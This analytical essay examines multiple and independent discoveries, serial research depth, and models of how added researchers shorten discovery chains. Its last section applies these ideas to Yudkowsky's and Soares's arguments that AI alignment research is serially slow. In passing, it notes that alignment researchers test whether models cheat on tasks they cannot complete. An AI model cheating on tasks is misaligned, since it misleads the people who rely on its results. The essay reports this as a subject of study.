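The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Borjas and Doran (2012) report in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* that Soviet authorities opened letters from abroad and required mathematicians to get special permission to publish in other countries. After a political campaign against the mathematician Nikolai Luzin in 1936, his colleagues published almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian.

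By the 1980s Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised in different fields. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, so if both countries had divided their effort in the same way, every field would have had about 0.33 Soviet papers for each American one. Between 1984 and 1989 the actual ratio was 1.4 in integral equations and 0.06 in statistics. Borjas and Doran trace much of the difference to influential founders. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow around probability and related subjects, while John Milnor at Princeton and Raoul Bott at Harvard drew students into the topology of manifolds. Money and politics also contributed, since Soviet researchers had less computing equipment and statistics was dangerous because it could involve sensitive data.

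These causes changed what mathematicians paid attention to. None of them was a missing theorem, so the publication figures alone can't show whether Americans lacked results that the Soviets had. Events after contact resumed are more informative. The share of American citations going to Soviet research roughly tripled after 1990. Even Soviet papers from before 1990 gained about 40% compared with their earlier trend, which better new Soviet work can't explain. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. He then learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. This is one anecdote, but it describes results that a large community wanted and had not found in two decades.

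Clancy compares this with the low repeat rates found in scientific papers. Taken literally, those rates imply that if the separation had been complete, most Soviet ideas would have been unknown in the United States. Clancy doubts that the gap was so large, because the arrival of Soviet mathematics had little effect on the total number of papers or citations. But the Soviet mathematicians who arrived competed with Americans for jobs and journal space, which would have held down the total regardless of how much of their work was new.

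The separation was also incomplete. American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but translated work could still go unread. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had found a radiation belt with an unexpected boundary 40,000 miles from Earth. According to a passage that Borjas and Doran quote, Soviet rockets had discovered the same belt in 1959, and English translations had reported it in 1960 and 1961.

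### Secret work on nuclear reactors

Isolated researchers sometimes do reach the same result. Kelly, in *What Technology Wants*, cites the historian Spencer Weart's study of nuclear research during the Second World War. Six teams, one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union and three in the United States, independently found what physicists know as the four-factor formula:

$$k = \eta\,\varepsilon\,p\,f$$

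In a reactor large enough to ignore leakage, $k$ is the number of neutrons in each generation for every neutron in the one before. When fuel absorbs a slow neutron, it releases $\eta$ new neutrons on average. The factor $\varepsilon$ accounts for the few extra neutrons from fissions caused by fast neutrons, $p$ is the fraction of neutrons that slow down without being lost, and $f$ is the fraction of slow neutrons that the fuel absorbs. With illustrative values of 1.33, 1.03, 0.88 and 0.88, their product $k$ is about 1.06. A chain reaction can sustain itself only if $k$ is at least 1.

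The teams had all read the same early papers on fission, and they all needed to know whether a chain reaction would work. The formula describes, step by step, what can happen to a neutron, so it is not surprising that several physicists wrote it down. They used different notation and made different assumptions, and four of the teams largely ignored the formula as mere theory. Espionage makes the Soviet team's independence less certain, but it is hard to dispute that the German and American teams worked independently.

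The main difference between the nuclear teams and the mathematicians in Moscow and Princeton is that the nuclear teams had the same question to answer, while the mathematicians could choose their own. Shared prerequisites seem to produce the same discovery reliably when people also share a narrow goal, and much less reliably otherwise.

### Inventions on separate continents

Kelly also argues that civilisations with little or no contact invented things in the same order. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia. People in the Americas also made 22 of them. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the sequences and found a correlation of 0.93 for the three regions and 0.85 when he included the Americas. A correlation of 1 would mean identical sequences.

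These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose the 53 innovations fall into four equally large eras, and every region goes through the eras in the same order but makes the innovations within each era in a random order. The expected rank correlation between two regions is then about 0.94 (roughly $1 - 1/k^2$ for $k$ equal eras). A value of 0.93 could therefore arise even if only the broad order is fixed, such as simple stone tools long before metal, and the order within each era is not.

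Troeng's list also includes only innovations that all three regions made, so it can't show how many a region never made. Three or four regions are a small sample of histories, and they were not fully independent. The first Americans came from Asia and brought their skills with them, and Africa, Europe and Asia are joined by land. Kelly estimates that inventions spread a few miles a year in prehistory. At two miles a year, an invention would travel 4,000 miles in 2,000 years, and archaeologists often can't date an invention's first appearance in a region more precisely than that.

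The blowgun is a better case of independent invention. Hunters in the Americas and in Southeast Asia both used poisoned darts padded with fiber, held the pipe with both hands near the mouth, and moved its far end in small circles while aiming. These shared details are all useful, so they are poor evidence of copying, and archaeologists have found no sign of sustained contact across the Pacific. This shows that two peoples can invent the same thing independently, but it isn't evidence about the order in which they invented everything else.

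Kelly lists some orderings that have an obvious reason, such as thread before textiles, and others for which he knows of no reason, such as rock art before sewing. He counts both as evidence that technology follows a set path, but sewing doesn't depend on rock art. If rock art did come first everywhere, something other than dependence can produce a regular order. Population growth might explain it, or the order might only appear regular because paint on rock outlasts thread.

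Kelly also says that metalwork always followed pottery, but people at Çayönü, in what is now Turkey, were hammering copper into small objects before anyone in the region made pottery. Smelting may have had to follow pottery, since potters learned how to reach high temperatures. Farming and pottery came in opposite orders in different places. Hunter-gatherers in Japan made pots thousands of years before they farmed, while people in the Near East farmed for more than a thousand years before making pots.

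### Inventions that came late

If prerequisites set the date of a discovery as well as its order, few discoveries should come long after their prerequisites are in place. The maser, the forerunner of the laser, seems to be a counterexample. It amplifies microwaves by stimulated emission, in which a passing wave makes excited molecules release their energy in step with it. Einstein described stimulated emission in 1917, but the physicist Charles Townes conceived the maser only in 1951. In an essay quoted by (Roughly) Daily, Brian Potter draws on the historian Joan Bromberg to argue that the maser's scientific and technological predecessors had been in place for decades.

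The length of the wait depends on what the maser needed. Engineers had few good ways of producing microwaves before the late 1930s, and wartime radar greatly improved them. Counted from the end of the war, the wait for Townes was about six years. Two Soviet physicists, Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov, independently developed the same idea at about the same time, which suggests that something had changed recently. Radar may have supplied the missing equipment, or it may have supplied people who were likely to think of the idea, since many physicists learned radio engineering by working on it.

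To find out whether such waits are common, Potter asked the AI model Claude to estimate when each of 166 major inventions first became plausible and when it became straightforward. Of these, 107 (64%) came no more than 50 years after they became plausible, and 150 (90%) came no more than 50 years after they became straightforward. More than half appeared within about ten years of becoming straightforward. But 30 came more than a century after they became plausible, including eight that came more than a thousand years after.

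Jason Crawford argues in Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* that a delay is interesting only if it is abnormally long. Potter's figures give a rough idea of what is normal. If every invention had a 7% chance of appearing in each year after it became straightforward, about half would appear within ten years, much as in his data. But only four or five of his 166 inventions would take more than 50 years, and 16 did. Chance explains some of the long waits, but probably not all.

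Potter cautions that these dates are an AI's best guess rather than the work of experts. Claude learned from histories written with hindsight, which probably makes the gaps look too short. The list also leaves out every invention that has been possible for centuries but that nobody has made yet.

Potter found that the gaps shrank over time. All 60 inventions made after 1900 appeared within 50 years of becoming straightforward. He thinks people have become better at noticing opportunities. The gaps may also have shrunk because later inventions, such as the transistor, depended more on recent science, so there was less time for them to be delayed.

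Some long waits for an invention turn out to have good explanations. There was little reason to make a hypodermic needle before chemists had a drug worth injecting, such as morphine, first isolated in the early nineteenth century. Few people needed a safety brake for lifts until engines made lifts common. General anaesthesia was extremely dangerous to develop, and the Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishu crippled his mother and blinded his wife while working out the dose. But Potter could find no such explanation for why the safety pin came so late, when it would have been useful much earlier.

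Mathematics offers an even clearer example, because a theorem needs no materials or customers. In 1899 Frank Morley discovered that if you divide each angle of any triangle into three equal parts, the neighbouring dividing lines meet at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The ancient Greeks had all the concepts needed to state this, and it has short proofs by elementary methods, but as far as we know, nobody found it for more than two thousand years. Perhaps geometers avoided the subject because they couldn't trisect angles with a ruler and compass.

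For a physical invention, historians could check for missing prerequisites by asking craftspeople to build it with only the tools and materials of an earlier period. Failure would suggest that something was missing, while success would rule out missing tools and materials but not missing ideas, since the craftspeople would already know what they were trying to make.

### Maps of dependencies

A more explicit way to study chains is to draw them. Étienne Fortier-Dubois's *Historical Tech Tree*, for example, is an online map that connects technologies from stone tools to the present. The hard part is deciding when to draw a connection. Historians can often establish that an inventor used, improved or took inspiration from an earlier device, but rarely that the device was a prerequisite, because there may have been other ways to reach the same invention.

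The discovery of Neptune shows how much difference this makes. After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers found over the following decades that it did not move quite as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each suspected that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. Kelly notes that their calculated orbits differed but happened to put the planet in nearly the same place in 1846. That September, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune on his first night of searching near the position Le Verrier had predicted.

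On a dependency map, the discovery of Neptune looks like a chain of five steps: the telescope, Uranus, the irregularities in its motion, the predicted position, and Neptune. Newton's theory joins from a side branch. But an astronomer could have found Neptune as Herschel found Uranus, by searching the sky. Galileo recorded it in 1612 and 1613 while watching Jupiter, but took it for a star. Astronomers in Paris recorded it twice in 1795 but did not realise it had moved.

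Neptune is too faint for the naked eye, so the telescope was a prerequisite for finding it. Discovering Uranus and developing Newton's theory were part of the route people actually took, but they weren't prerequisites, because they only reduced the searching needed. Neptune always stays within two degrees of the Sun's yearly path through the stars, so without them an astronomer would have had to search a band of about 1,440 square degrees. At ten square degrees a night, that would take 144 clear nights, followed by a second pass to see which "star" had moved. Twelve astronomers could have made each pass in 12 nights. A large enough search could therefore have replaced three of the five steps.

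The same point can be put as a formula. If discovery $B$ needs everything on one particular route, its depth along that route is one more than that of its deepest requirement. If there are several routes, the serial depth is that of the shallowest:

$$d(B) = 1 + \min_{\text{routes } r}\ \max_{A \in r}\ d(A)$$

If the telescope counts as step one, Neptune has a depth of five by calculation and two by search, so its serial depth is two. A map that records only the historical route overstates the depth whenever a shorter route existed. It could also understate the depth if it omits something essential, such as a material so familiar that nobody mentions it.

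The order in which countries adopt technologies is a separate question from prerequisites for discovery, though the two are easy to confuse. Engineers developed landline telephones before mobile ones, but many people in poor countries bought a mobile phone without ever having a landline. Reliable electricity was harder to skip. Kelly describes a project to computerise Ethiopia's hospitals that was abandoned because they lacked it.

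The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term *adjacent possible* for everything that is one step away from what already exists. The number of possible steps can be very large, although Kelly writes of "the next adjacent technological step", as if there were usually only one. For example, 100 existing components can form 4,950 pairs. If one pair in a hundred is useful, about 50 inventions are available at once. Two isolated communities that each made ten of those 50 at random would have only about two in common. Every invention would depend on earlier ones, yet the communities would seem to have developed in different directions, much as Soviet and American mathematicians did.

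### How tightly chains set dates

Chains of prerequisites are real, but the evidence supports only part of claim 3. Prerequisites limit how early a discovery can come, but they don't fix the order of discoveries that don't depend on each other. Nobody has shown that the chains are usually long. The chains in histories and maps may often be too long because they include predecessors that weren't necessary.

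Even a chain with no alternative routes would set dates only loosely. Suppose ten discoveries must come in a strict order, and each has a 7% chance of being made in any year once the one before it is complete. The average wait for each is about 14 years, so the tenth would come after about 143 years on average, with a standard deviation of about 44 years. If history could be rerun many times, the discoveries would come in the same order every time, but the date of the last would often differ by decades.

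## What extra researchers can speed up

Those ten discoveries would come sooner if more people were looking for them. How much sooner depends on what fills the 14 years between one discovery and the next. Some of that time may pass because nobody has had the right idea yet, and more people can shorten that part. The rest may be work that takes a fixed time, such as a medical trial that measures how many patients are alive after five years. Extra doctors could enrol the patients faster, but they would still have to follow them for five years.

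### A model of steps and searches

A simple model keeps the two kinds of time apart. Suppose a goal requires $k$ steps in a fixed order. Each step starts with a *minimum step time* of $m$ years, which no number of added researchers can shorten. Then $N$ researchers search for the answer independently, and each finds it at a constant rate of $h$ a year. As soon as one of them succeeds, the next step begins. The researchers' combined rate is $Nh$, so a search takes $1/(Nh)$ years on average, and the expected time to reach the goal is

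$$T = k\left(m + \frac{1}{Nh}\right)$$

The other $N-1$ researchers don't hear about a discovery until the disclosure delay of $d$ years has passed. If they keep searching until then, the chance that at least one of them repeats the discovery is

$$R = 1 - e^{-(N-1)hd}$$

No real field meets these assumptions, and the numbers here are only meant to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose the goal has ten steps and the disclosure delay is one year. Let $h$ be 0.01, so that a researcher working alone would need a century per step on average.

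| Researchers | Minimum step time | Average search per step | Expected total | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5 years | 50 years | 17% |
| 200 | 0 | 6 months | 5 years | 86% |
| 20 | 4 years | 5 years | 90 years | 17% |
| 200 | 4 years | 6 months | 45 years | 86% |

With ten times as many researchers, the total time falls by 90% if there is no minimum step time, but only by half, from 90 years to 45, if the minimum is four years. The saving is 45 years in both cases. Without a minimum step time, the goal takes 1,000 researcher-years whether 20 people work for 50 years or 200 people work for five. With a minimum of four years, the work required rises from 1,800 researcher-years to 9,000, unless people can do something useful while they wait.

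Each extra researcher also saves less time than the one before. Adding 20 people to the first 20 brings the goal 25 years closer, but adding them to 200 brings it less than six months closer.

Under the formula for the total, the next step can begin before most researchers have heard about the last one, which is realistic only if the discoverer's own colleagues can take over. If everyone has to wait for the news, the disclosure delay adds a year to each step, and the totals without a minimum step time rise from 50 and 5 years to 60 and 15. The 200 researchers would then spend ten of their 15 years waiting for results. Announcing each result after a month would cut the 15 years to about six. Adding researchers could not achieve that, because it would shorten only the five years of search. Faster announcements would also cut the repeat rate from 86% to 15%, so a fall in multiples can be a sign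 that science is speeding up.

### What the repeat rate can reveal

The formula for the repeat rate doesn't include $k$ or $m$, so a field could have an 86% repeat rate whether its goal was two steps away or two hundred, and whether each step took at least a day or at least a decade. Frequent multiples are therefore not evidence of a long chain.

The repeat rate does put a limit on the search time. Rearranging the formula gives

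$$\frac{1}{Nh} < \frac{d}{-\ln(1-R)}$$

With a disclosure delay of one year, a repeat rate of 86% means that the average search takes at most about six months. Extra researchers can shorten only the search, so they can't save more than that on a step. At a repeat rate of 17% the limit is a little over five years, and at 3% it is about 33 years.

If multiples are common, extra researchers would probably save little time per step, because plenty of people are already searching. That reason would apply equally to a chain with one step. Extra researchers might save years on each step if multiples are rare. In the model, the same ten steps have a repeat rate of 17% or 86% depending on how many people work on them, whereas the popular argument treats the frequency of multiples as a fixed fact about science.

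The limit is also proportional to the disclosure delay. If discoverers typically waited twenty years to publish, as Darwin did, a repeat rate of 86% would be compatible with searches that took ten years.

Extra researchers can speed up every step in a chain, even though nobody can start on a step before the earlier ones are complete, because each step comes within reach at some point. If 200 people work on the problem from the start instead of 20, they save four and a half years on each of the ten steps, or 45 years in total. If the extra 180 arrive when nine steps are complete, they can speed up only the last one, which saves four and a half years. Claim 3, that extra researchers mainly speed up the step now within reach, is true at any one moment, but the savings add up for as long as the researchers stay.

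### The famous gaps

The gap between two independent discoveries gives a rough estimate of the search time. In the model, the gap averages $1/((N-1)h)$ years, which is almost equal to the search time when many people are searching and twice the search time when only two are. The gap was nine years for calculus and nineteen for natural selection. Taken at face value, the nine-year gap suggests that doubling the number of people close to calculus would have brought it forward by four or five years.

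One pair of discoverers is very weak evidence of the average wait, though, because such waits vary widely. The second inventor of calculus came nine years after the first. There would be a one in forty chance of a gap that long or longer if the average wait were 2.4 years, and of a gap that short or shorter if it were 355 years. The 95% confidence interval for the average wait therefore runs from 2.4 to 355 years. For natural selection, it runs from about five to about 750 years.

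Short gaps are even less informative, because a recorded gap can't be longer than the disclosure delay. If the second discovery is equally likely at any moment, recorded gaps average less than half the delay. In a field where news takes a year to spread, they average under six months even if a second discovery would normally take a century. A gap of under two years, as with the telephone, might mean the field was crowded or only that news travelled fast.

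A larger sample that includes discoveries nobody repeated would give a much better estimate. Suppose 100 discoveries in one field each stayed unknown for a year, and other people repeated 17 of them, on average halfway through the year. That would be 17 repeats in 91.5 years of opportunity (83 full years and 17 half-years), or one every 5.4 years. The 95% interval would run from about three to nine years, narrow enough to help someone decide whether to hire.

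### Unequal researchers, shared blind spots and crowding

Real researchers differ in ability. Suppose one of the 20 researchers in the example has a rate of 0.1 a year, and the other 19 have a combined rate of 0.1. The average search still takes five years, but the repeat rate falls from 17% to 14%, because when the best researcher succeeds first, only half of the searching power is left to repeat the discovery. In an extreme case, one person working alone at a rate of two a year would finish each step in six months on average, and nobody would repeat the work. The limit on the search time still holds, but a low repeat rate no longer means that the search is slow.

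Recruitment also speeds up the search less when the recruits are less able than the existing researchers. If the 180 recruits are half as productive as the original 20, the search time for each step falls to about 11 months instead of six, and the ten steps take nine years instead of five.

A more serious problem arises when researchers are not independent. People who had the same teachers and read the same papers tend to try the same ideas and overlook the same possibilities. If 200 researchers belonged to ten schools of twenty, and the members of each school all tried the same thing at the same time, they would find the answer no faster than ten individuals. A search would take ten years on average instead of six months. All twenty members of the successful school would find the answer together, and a historian who counted them as independent would record a repeat rate of 100% and conclude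 that the search had taken no time.

Shared blind spots can therefore produce both many multiples and slow progress. The remedy is to recruit people who think differently, since more people of the same kind would add nothing. Persi Diaconis's twenty years on one problem are an example, since the relevant work was in the Soviet Union.

Researchers also choose what to work on, and many choose the same things. In a later study of structural biology, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) looked at 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had deposited before. They again predicted how many citations each structure would attract, and called this its potential. The chance of a race between teams was about 10% for structures at the 90th percentile of potential and about 6% for those at the 10th.

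*Dynamic Urn-Ball Discovery* (Luttmer, 2021) treats undiscovered products as a commons, like a fishing ground that anyone may use. Each person who searches leaves less for the others to find, and if the first finder gets a patent, too many people may join the search.

Crowding matters most for a chain when one of its steps looks unimportant. In the earlier example of ten steps with no minimum step time, suppose nine steps attract 200 researchers each, while the tenth attracts two because hardly anyone sees what it is for. The nine crowded steps take four and a half years altogether, and the neglected one takes fifty. The whole chain therefore takes 54.5 years, but the average repeat rate of 78% would suggest a search time of under eight months per step and less than seven years in total. Doubling the number of researchers on the nine crowded steps would save a little over two years, while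 adding two people to the neglected step would save 25.

A repeat rate averaged over a whole field can therefore be badly misleading about a particular goal within it. Clancy worries about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, and this worry is most serious when such an idea is a prerequisite for something everybody wants.

### Patent races

The model also assumes that researchers work equally hard however many rivals they have. Economists who study patent races drop this assumption. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, $n$ identical firms compete for a prize that goes only to the first to succeed. Each firm chooses an amount $x$ to spend at the start, which buys it a success rate of $h(x)$. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the combined rate, and the expected date of the first success is

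$$\frac{1}{n\,h(x)}$$

This is the same search time, but $h$ now depends on how much the firms decide to spend. Loury found that each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, because it has a smaller chance of earning the money back. Under a mild assumption about how firms respond to each other, the discovery still comes earlier, because the added firms more than offset the drop in each firm's effort. For example, suppose doubling the firms from 20 to 40 lowers each firm's rate from 0.01 to 0.008 per year. The expected wait then falls from five years to just over three. It would have fallen to two and a half if each firm's rate had stayed the same.

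Whether competition makes each researcher work harder or less hard can depend on when firms pay for the research. Lee and Wilde (1980) revised the model so that firms pay a fixed cost at the start and a running cost until one of them succeeds. Each firm then spends more as the number of rivals grows. More rivals still reduce a firm's chance of winning, but the firm also expects to pay the running cost for less time. If each firm's rate rose from 0.01 to 0.012, doubling the number of firms would cut the wait from five years to about two. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this literature, found that theory offers no general prediction about how competition affects innovation. He did not think this made the models useless, because each makes a clear prediction for the conditions it describes.

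In Loury's model, competition also wastes resources. A firm that spends more improves its own chance of winning partly by reducing other firms' chances, and it ignores their loss. For a given number of firms, each one spends more than would be best for society, and too many firms may enter the race. The discovery comes sooner, but the extra spending exceeds the value of the time saved.

Both models assume that a firm's past research has no effect on its chance of success today. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that no firm can then pull ahead, so all compete hard until the end. If progress accumulates and rivals can see it, a firm that falls slightly behind may give up unless it has some way to jump ahead. Extra entrants might then drop out soon after the race begins, so adding them would save much less time than the formula predicts.

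Scientists who lose a race also keep more of the reward than firms that lose a patent race. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* reports that structural biologists who finish second are nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal and receive 21% fewer citations. Because this penalty is far from a total loss, scientists have less reason than Loury's firms to stay away from a crowded problem.

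### The duplication parameter

Growth economists often summarise all this duplication in one number. In a model of economic growth published in 1995, Charles Jones wrote the rate at which new ideas appear as

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{\varphi}$$

where $L$ is the number of researchers, $A$ is the existing stock of ideas and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\varphi$ allows earlier ideas to make new ones easier or harder to find. The exponent $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1, is the duplication parameter. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers produce ideas twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they produce ideas only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them do the same work as others.

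The step-and-search model has a $\lambda$ of 1 during the search, since ten times as many researchers find the answer ten times as fast. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, going from 20 researchers to 200 would shorten each search from five years to 19 months, rather than to six months. The ten steps would then take about 16 years with no minimum step time, or about 56 years with a four-year minimum added to each search.

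Researchers start to duplicate each other's work as soon as they go for a while without seeing each other's results. Suppose they compare notes once a year. The chance that at least one of them has succeeded is 18% with 20 researchers and 86% with 200, so ten times as many researchers raise the chance less than fivefold. Over this range $\lambda$ is about 0.68. Between two researchers and 20 it is 0.96, because two people rarely succeed in the same year. *Market Structure and Schumpeterian Growth* also models growth in separate periods. In its model, firms sometimes innovate at the same time, and each extra unit of research adds less than the last. If firms that tie then undercut each other's prices, the industry's total demand for research inputs doesn't depend on how many firms are doing research, so adding firms would divide the same amount of research among more of them.

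These calculations suggest that $\lambda$ should be lower in crowded fields than in empty ones, so a single value for the whole economy is a rough average. Inferring $\lambda$ from repeat rates is also risky. If only about 3% of projects end with someone else publishing the same result, finished duplicates can't waste much of the total effort. A value of $\lambda$ far below 1 would then need other causes, such as less able recruits, projects abandoned halfway, or papers that overlap without being the same.

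Jones's equation has no minimum step time, so with enough researchers new ideas could arrive arbitrarily fast. In the step-and-search model, the total time cannot fall below $km$, which is 40 years in the example with a four-year minimum. The economist Philip Trammell's ceiling on parallel research is a similar limit.

### Racing and quality

Part of what looks like a minimum step time may be a choice. Scientists decide how long to check and improve a result before they publish it, and a rival gives them a reason to stop early. Hill and Stein model this decision as a trade-off. A scientist who spends $t$ years on a project of potential $P$ expects a reward of

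$$e^{-rt}\,P\,Q(t)\,\big[\pi c_1 + (1-\pi)c_2\big]$$

where $Q(t)$ is the quality of the work, which rises with time but more and more slowly, and $r$ is the rate at which the scientist discounts later rewards. The chance of finishing first is $\pi$, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the shares of credit for finishing first and second. Waiting improves quality but lowers $\pi$ if somebody else may be working on the same problem. The more likely a rival is, the sooner the scientist should publish. Important projects attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will do their most important work in the greatest hurry.

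Structural biology is a good place to test this because crystallographers have objective measures of how well a proposed structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th and 10th percentiles of potential. Scientists typically took 1.8 years from collecting the data to depositing the structure, but they finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality result is more secure than the speed result. When they compared projects led by the same scientist, the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant, while a quality difference of about half a standard deviation remained.

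Important proteins might be harder to solve well, but allowing for the size of each protein reduced the quality difference by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also compared other laboratories with the structural genomics consortia, whose scientists receive public money to solve a wide variety of proteins and publish papers on only about a fifth of them. These scientists have less to gain from finishing first. Quality fell less steeply with potential in their work than in other laboratories, as one would expect if racing, and not difficulty alone, caused much of the decline.

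In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine that they had preliminary results for a project. Those told that a rival was very unlikely said they would take 17 months to finish and submit the paper, while those told that a rival was very likely said 11 months and planned slightly fewer checks. Only about one in ten of the biologists contacted gave complete answers, and people may not do what they say they would. But the answers agree with the deposit records, and researchers in other fields, from ecology to condensed-matter physics, also said they would hurry.

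Saving six months on each of ten steps would bring a goal five years closer, provided that the rushed results were good enough to build on, but in an example from Hill and Stein they are not. A team of biologists could spend a year on a structure and resolve details of 2.5 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), or spend six months and resolve only 3.0. A second team that later wants the sharper version has to grow new crystals and start almost from scratch, which takes another year. Together the two teams spend 18 months on a structure that one careful team could have finished in 12.

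Whether rushing shortens a chain therefore depends on how often the next step needs the better version. In this example, rushing saves six months per step but adds a year whenever someone has to redo the work before anyone can continue. It shortens the chain only if that happens in fewer than half of the steps. In structural biology, later deposits recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing. Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on these improvements since the archive opened in 1971, assuming a typical structure costs about $120,000. Using a range of costs per structure widens the estimate to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. That money paid for researchers to repeat completed steps when they could have been working on the next ones.

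This trade-off won't appear in every field. Hill and Stein expect racing to lower quality more where good work comes from steady effort than where it comes from a sudden breakthrough, since a mathematician with a complete proof gains little by waiting another six months to publish it. They also expect important problems to attract more competitors only where researchers agree in advance on which problems are important. Structural biologists can choose from a list of unsolved proteins, and in the survey, a project's importance had a larger effect on their expectation of a rival than it did in any other field.

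## The claim that alignment research needs years more than people

Alignment researchers study today's AI systems and prepare for future ones that may be more capable than the people supervising them. Some run experiments, such as testing whether a model cheats on tasks it can't complete. Others work on theory, such as what it means for a machine to have a goal.

*Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes an early version of the claim that alignment research is short of time. FAI stands for friendly AI, meaning AI with humane goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the most likely obstacle to building it was the "total serial research depth" of the theory required. He expected friendly AI to depend on insights that build on one another, whereas many people could assemble an unfriendly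 AI from separate pieces. He thought economic growth would speed up both kinds of research but help the unfriendly kind more, so he would have preferred a deadline of 2055 to one of 2035.

One critic replied that the argument relied on a long list of claims, and put the chance of all of them being true at less than 1%. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough supposedly necessary steps. He gave odds of 2:1 to 4:1 (67–80%) that friendly AI involves problems that rely heavily on insight and are harder to divide among people than the search for an unfriendly design. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, appears to disagree, according to an answer to the question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*.

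### Soares's toy model

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, quantified the argument in 2022. He was replying to researchers who admit that their work makes AI more capable but defend it by saying it helps alignment even more. He worried that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would arrive before anyone knew how to align it.

In his hypothetical example, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into pieces that take one person five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. He thought it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, and adding people would not speed up any of them.

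Soares doesn't say whether the four long pieces can run in parallel, but his example works only if they can. They would take 100 years one after another, so AGI in 26 years would come far too early whatever anyone did. They take 25 years in parallel, which leaves one year to spare. If somebody's research brings AGI forward by two years, it arrives after 24 years, one year before the long pieces are finished. Soares calls this a "death sentence", even if the same research completed all 900 of the other person-years.

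The 25 years are the minimum time for each long piece of work. Each piece could be a chain of many short steps or a single slow one, so the argument depends on the work being slow but not necessarily on a long chain of prerequisites.

Even in this model, the number of people can be the limiting factor. If 36 people each did five of the short pieces in turn, they would complete all 180 in 25 years, and four more people could do the long ones. Adding people to a field of 40 competent researchers would therefore save no time. But a field of 20 would need 50 years, so hiring another 20 people would save 25 years. If Soares's more realistic staffing figures apply to all the work, it takes 20 people to get one person's worth of useful research, and the field would need 800 people to finish in 25 years.

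The two lost years are also fatal only if AGI would otherwise arrive between 25 and 27 years from now, since a later date still leaves enough time and an earlier one never would have. Nobody knows the date, so the loss is better described as a lower chance of success. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next 50 years. Bringing it forward by two years cuts the chance of having enough time from 50% to 46%. Research that did this would break even if it raised the chance of finishing the short pieces from 80% to 87%, assuming the two chances are independent. If the chance of finishing them was already above 92%, even raising it to 100% would not make up for the lost time. In claiming that the divisible work is not the bottleneck, Soares is in effect saying that this chance is already too high for any improvement to make up for the lost time.

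### Why some pieces might take decades

Soares gives two historical reasons for expecting long stretches of serial work. The first is that some advances seem to need one person to spend years rebuilding a subject's basic concepts, in what he calls a "mountain lair". His examples are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reconstruction of algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations.

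Neither example supports a figure as long as 25 years. Einstein took about eight years, from 1907 to 1915, and spent part of that time on a theory that turned out to be wrong. A second Einstein pursuing a different idea might have shortened the search. Grothendieck wrote up his new foundations with Jean Dieudonné and developed much of the theory with students and colleagues in a seminar near Paris. Even if his vision was indispensable, other people could share the work that followed from it.

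Soares's second reason is that technical fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts. A new generation learns the techniques, is young enough to see past the old framework, and replaces it. He sees this pattern in mathematical analysis, the study of mathematical reasoning, and quantum physics. He thinks that if alignment needs three such replacements, even a large, well-funded field couldn't make them in five years, and that even 25 years would be fast.

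The need to replace researchers who absorbed flawed concepts is a better argument for a long minimum step time, because a student can't become an expert overnight. But the field could shorten the wait if, rather than train its own students, it recruited experienced mathematicians or physicists who never absorbed those concepts. Retraining them would take a few years per round.

Soares expects some alignment work to divide well among many people. Thousands could study how existing models behave, for example, because they could make observations at the same time. Theoretical work on minds and goals is his clearest example of serial research, and he puts much of the field's current work somewhere between the two.

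### Rival developers and the deadline

Soares cites simultaneous discovery as a reason to expect little time for alignment research once AGI is close. He imagines a conscientious researcher who proposes to advance AI now and stop just short of danger, so that alignment researchers can study something close to AGI. Soares replies that only a few years would be left by then, because if one group is close to AGI, other groups will soon have the same ideas. He also expects companies to publish most of the critical insights before they think of keeping them secret, other insights to leak through poor security, and enthusiasts to persuade themselves that it is safe to continue.

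Multiples are good evidence for this part of his case. They are most common when many capable people know that a problem is important, which is truer of the final steps towards AGI than of most science. The argument is about how quickly rivals catch up, so it doesn't depend on how long AGI took to develop.

Multiples add much less to his claim about alignment. They support the general idea that discoveries depend on earlier results, which almost nobody disputes, but we can't infer from them whether a step takes 25 years or 25 days. His own examples are also closer to singletons. If others had been about to make the same discoveries as Einstein and Grothendieck, nobody would have needed to wait for either of them.

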